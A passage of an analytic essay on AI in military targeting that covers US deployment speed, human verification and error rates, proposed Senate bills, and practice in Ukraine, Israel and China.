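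Hegseth's instructions favour speed. In his AI strategy of January 2026, he told officials to be able to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". His deputy's order on Maven that March also set a short deadline. After a dispute over safeguards that Anthropic wanted in its contract, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and turned to OpenAI.

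A force that identifies real threats faster may lose fewer of its own people, which is a serious argument for adopting AI quickly. Hegseth told senators that "we absolutely have to stay ahead", according to Good Morning America (2026). But 30 days is too short for crews to learn how a model fails.

### Whether people can check in time

Hegseth has also told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". According to every published account of Minab, people approved the strike, which is consistent with his statement but does not establish what they knew when they approved it. On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot write laws, held a hearing on AI in targeting. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports the witnesses' argument that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

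The known error rate cannot settle this. One wrong target in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate from one in 40,000 to one in 180. The known error count is also a minimum, because a missile that mistakenly hits an empty warehouse may go unnoticed. Even if AI leaves the error rate unchanged, striking ten times as many targets will produce about ten times as many errors.

Software might help people find targeting errors. The Decoder describes a proposal to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps, and The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Suppose five targets in a list of 1,000 are wrong, and a program flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the others. It would flag about 54 targets, which people could check in under 14 hours of work at 15 minutes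 each. That would be a large improvement if the program used sources other than the military's own records. But only about one flag in 12 would be a real error, so commanders in a hurry would again be tempted to ignore them.

Several senators have proposed stricter rules. Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that AI systems that use force make no more errors than trained operators. If operators make one error in 1,000 cases, showing this would take about 3,000 cases without an error, by the rule of three. Adam Schiff's bill would require tests in settings with a realistic civilian presence. A bill from Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would have the Pentagon study whether people lose skills as they work with AI, which is close to what Rochlin wanted to know. Just Security notes that the bills do not specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs.

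### Ukraine, Israel and China

Ukraine has adopted AI in smaller pieces. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. His company leaves the decision to strike to the operator, as do all the other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to the newspaper. This is the manufacturers' account of their own practice, not an army requirement, and Matviyuk wants more autonomy in future. AI is better at guiding a drone through the last stretch of its flight to a target that a person has chosen. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%.

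Much of the testing takes place in combat, and units tell developers directly what went wrong, as Ding would recommend. Units also have some authority over what they use, since they earn points for hits and can spend them on drones in an online market. They claim the points by submitting video of each hit. This gives Ukraine an unusually good record of its successes, but nobody earns points for reporting a strike on the wrong target. A mistaken strike by one small drone does less harm than a mistaken Tomahawk strike, and fewer civilians remain near the front, so Ukraine can accept risks from trial and error that Central Command cannot.

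In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the report, officers checked a sample and found the system about 90% accurate. They then often treated its output as if it were a human decision, and sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each person. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

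If the officers' account is right, Israel did test the system, but then treated the result as a reason to stop checking. Israel has sometimes disclosed errors much faster than the Pentagon. After it killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024, it published its main findings and dismissed two officers within days. Most of the victims were foreigners, and allied governments were demanding answers, so the case is weak evidence of how Israel handles errors that kill only Palestinians.

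China publishes far less about its military's mistakes, and it has not fought a major war since 1979. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in 2024 and found that defence experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust AI. Chinese military writers also complain that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions on their own. Leaders who share that opinion may well use AI to keep decisions at the top, where an outdated record would do the most damage.
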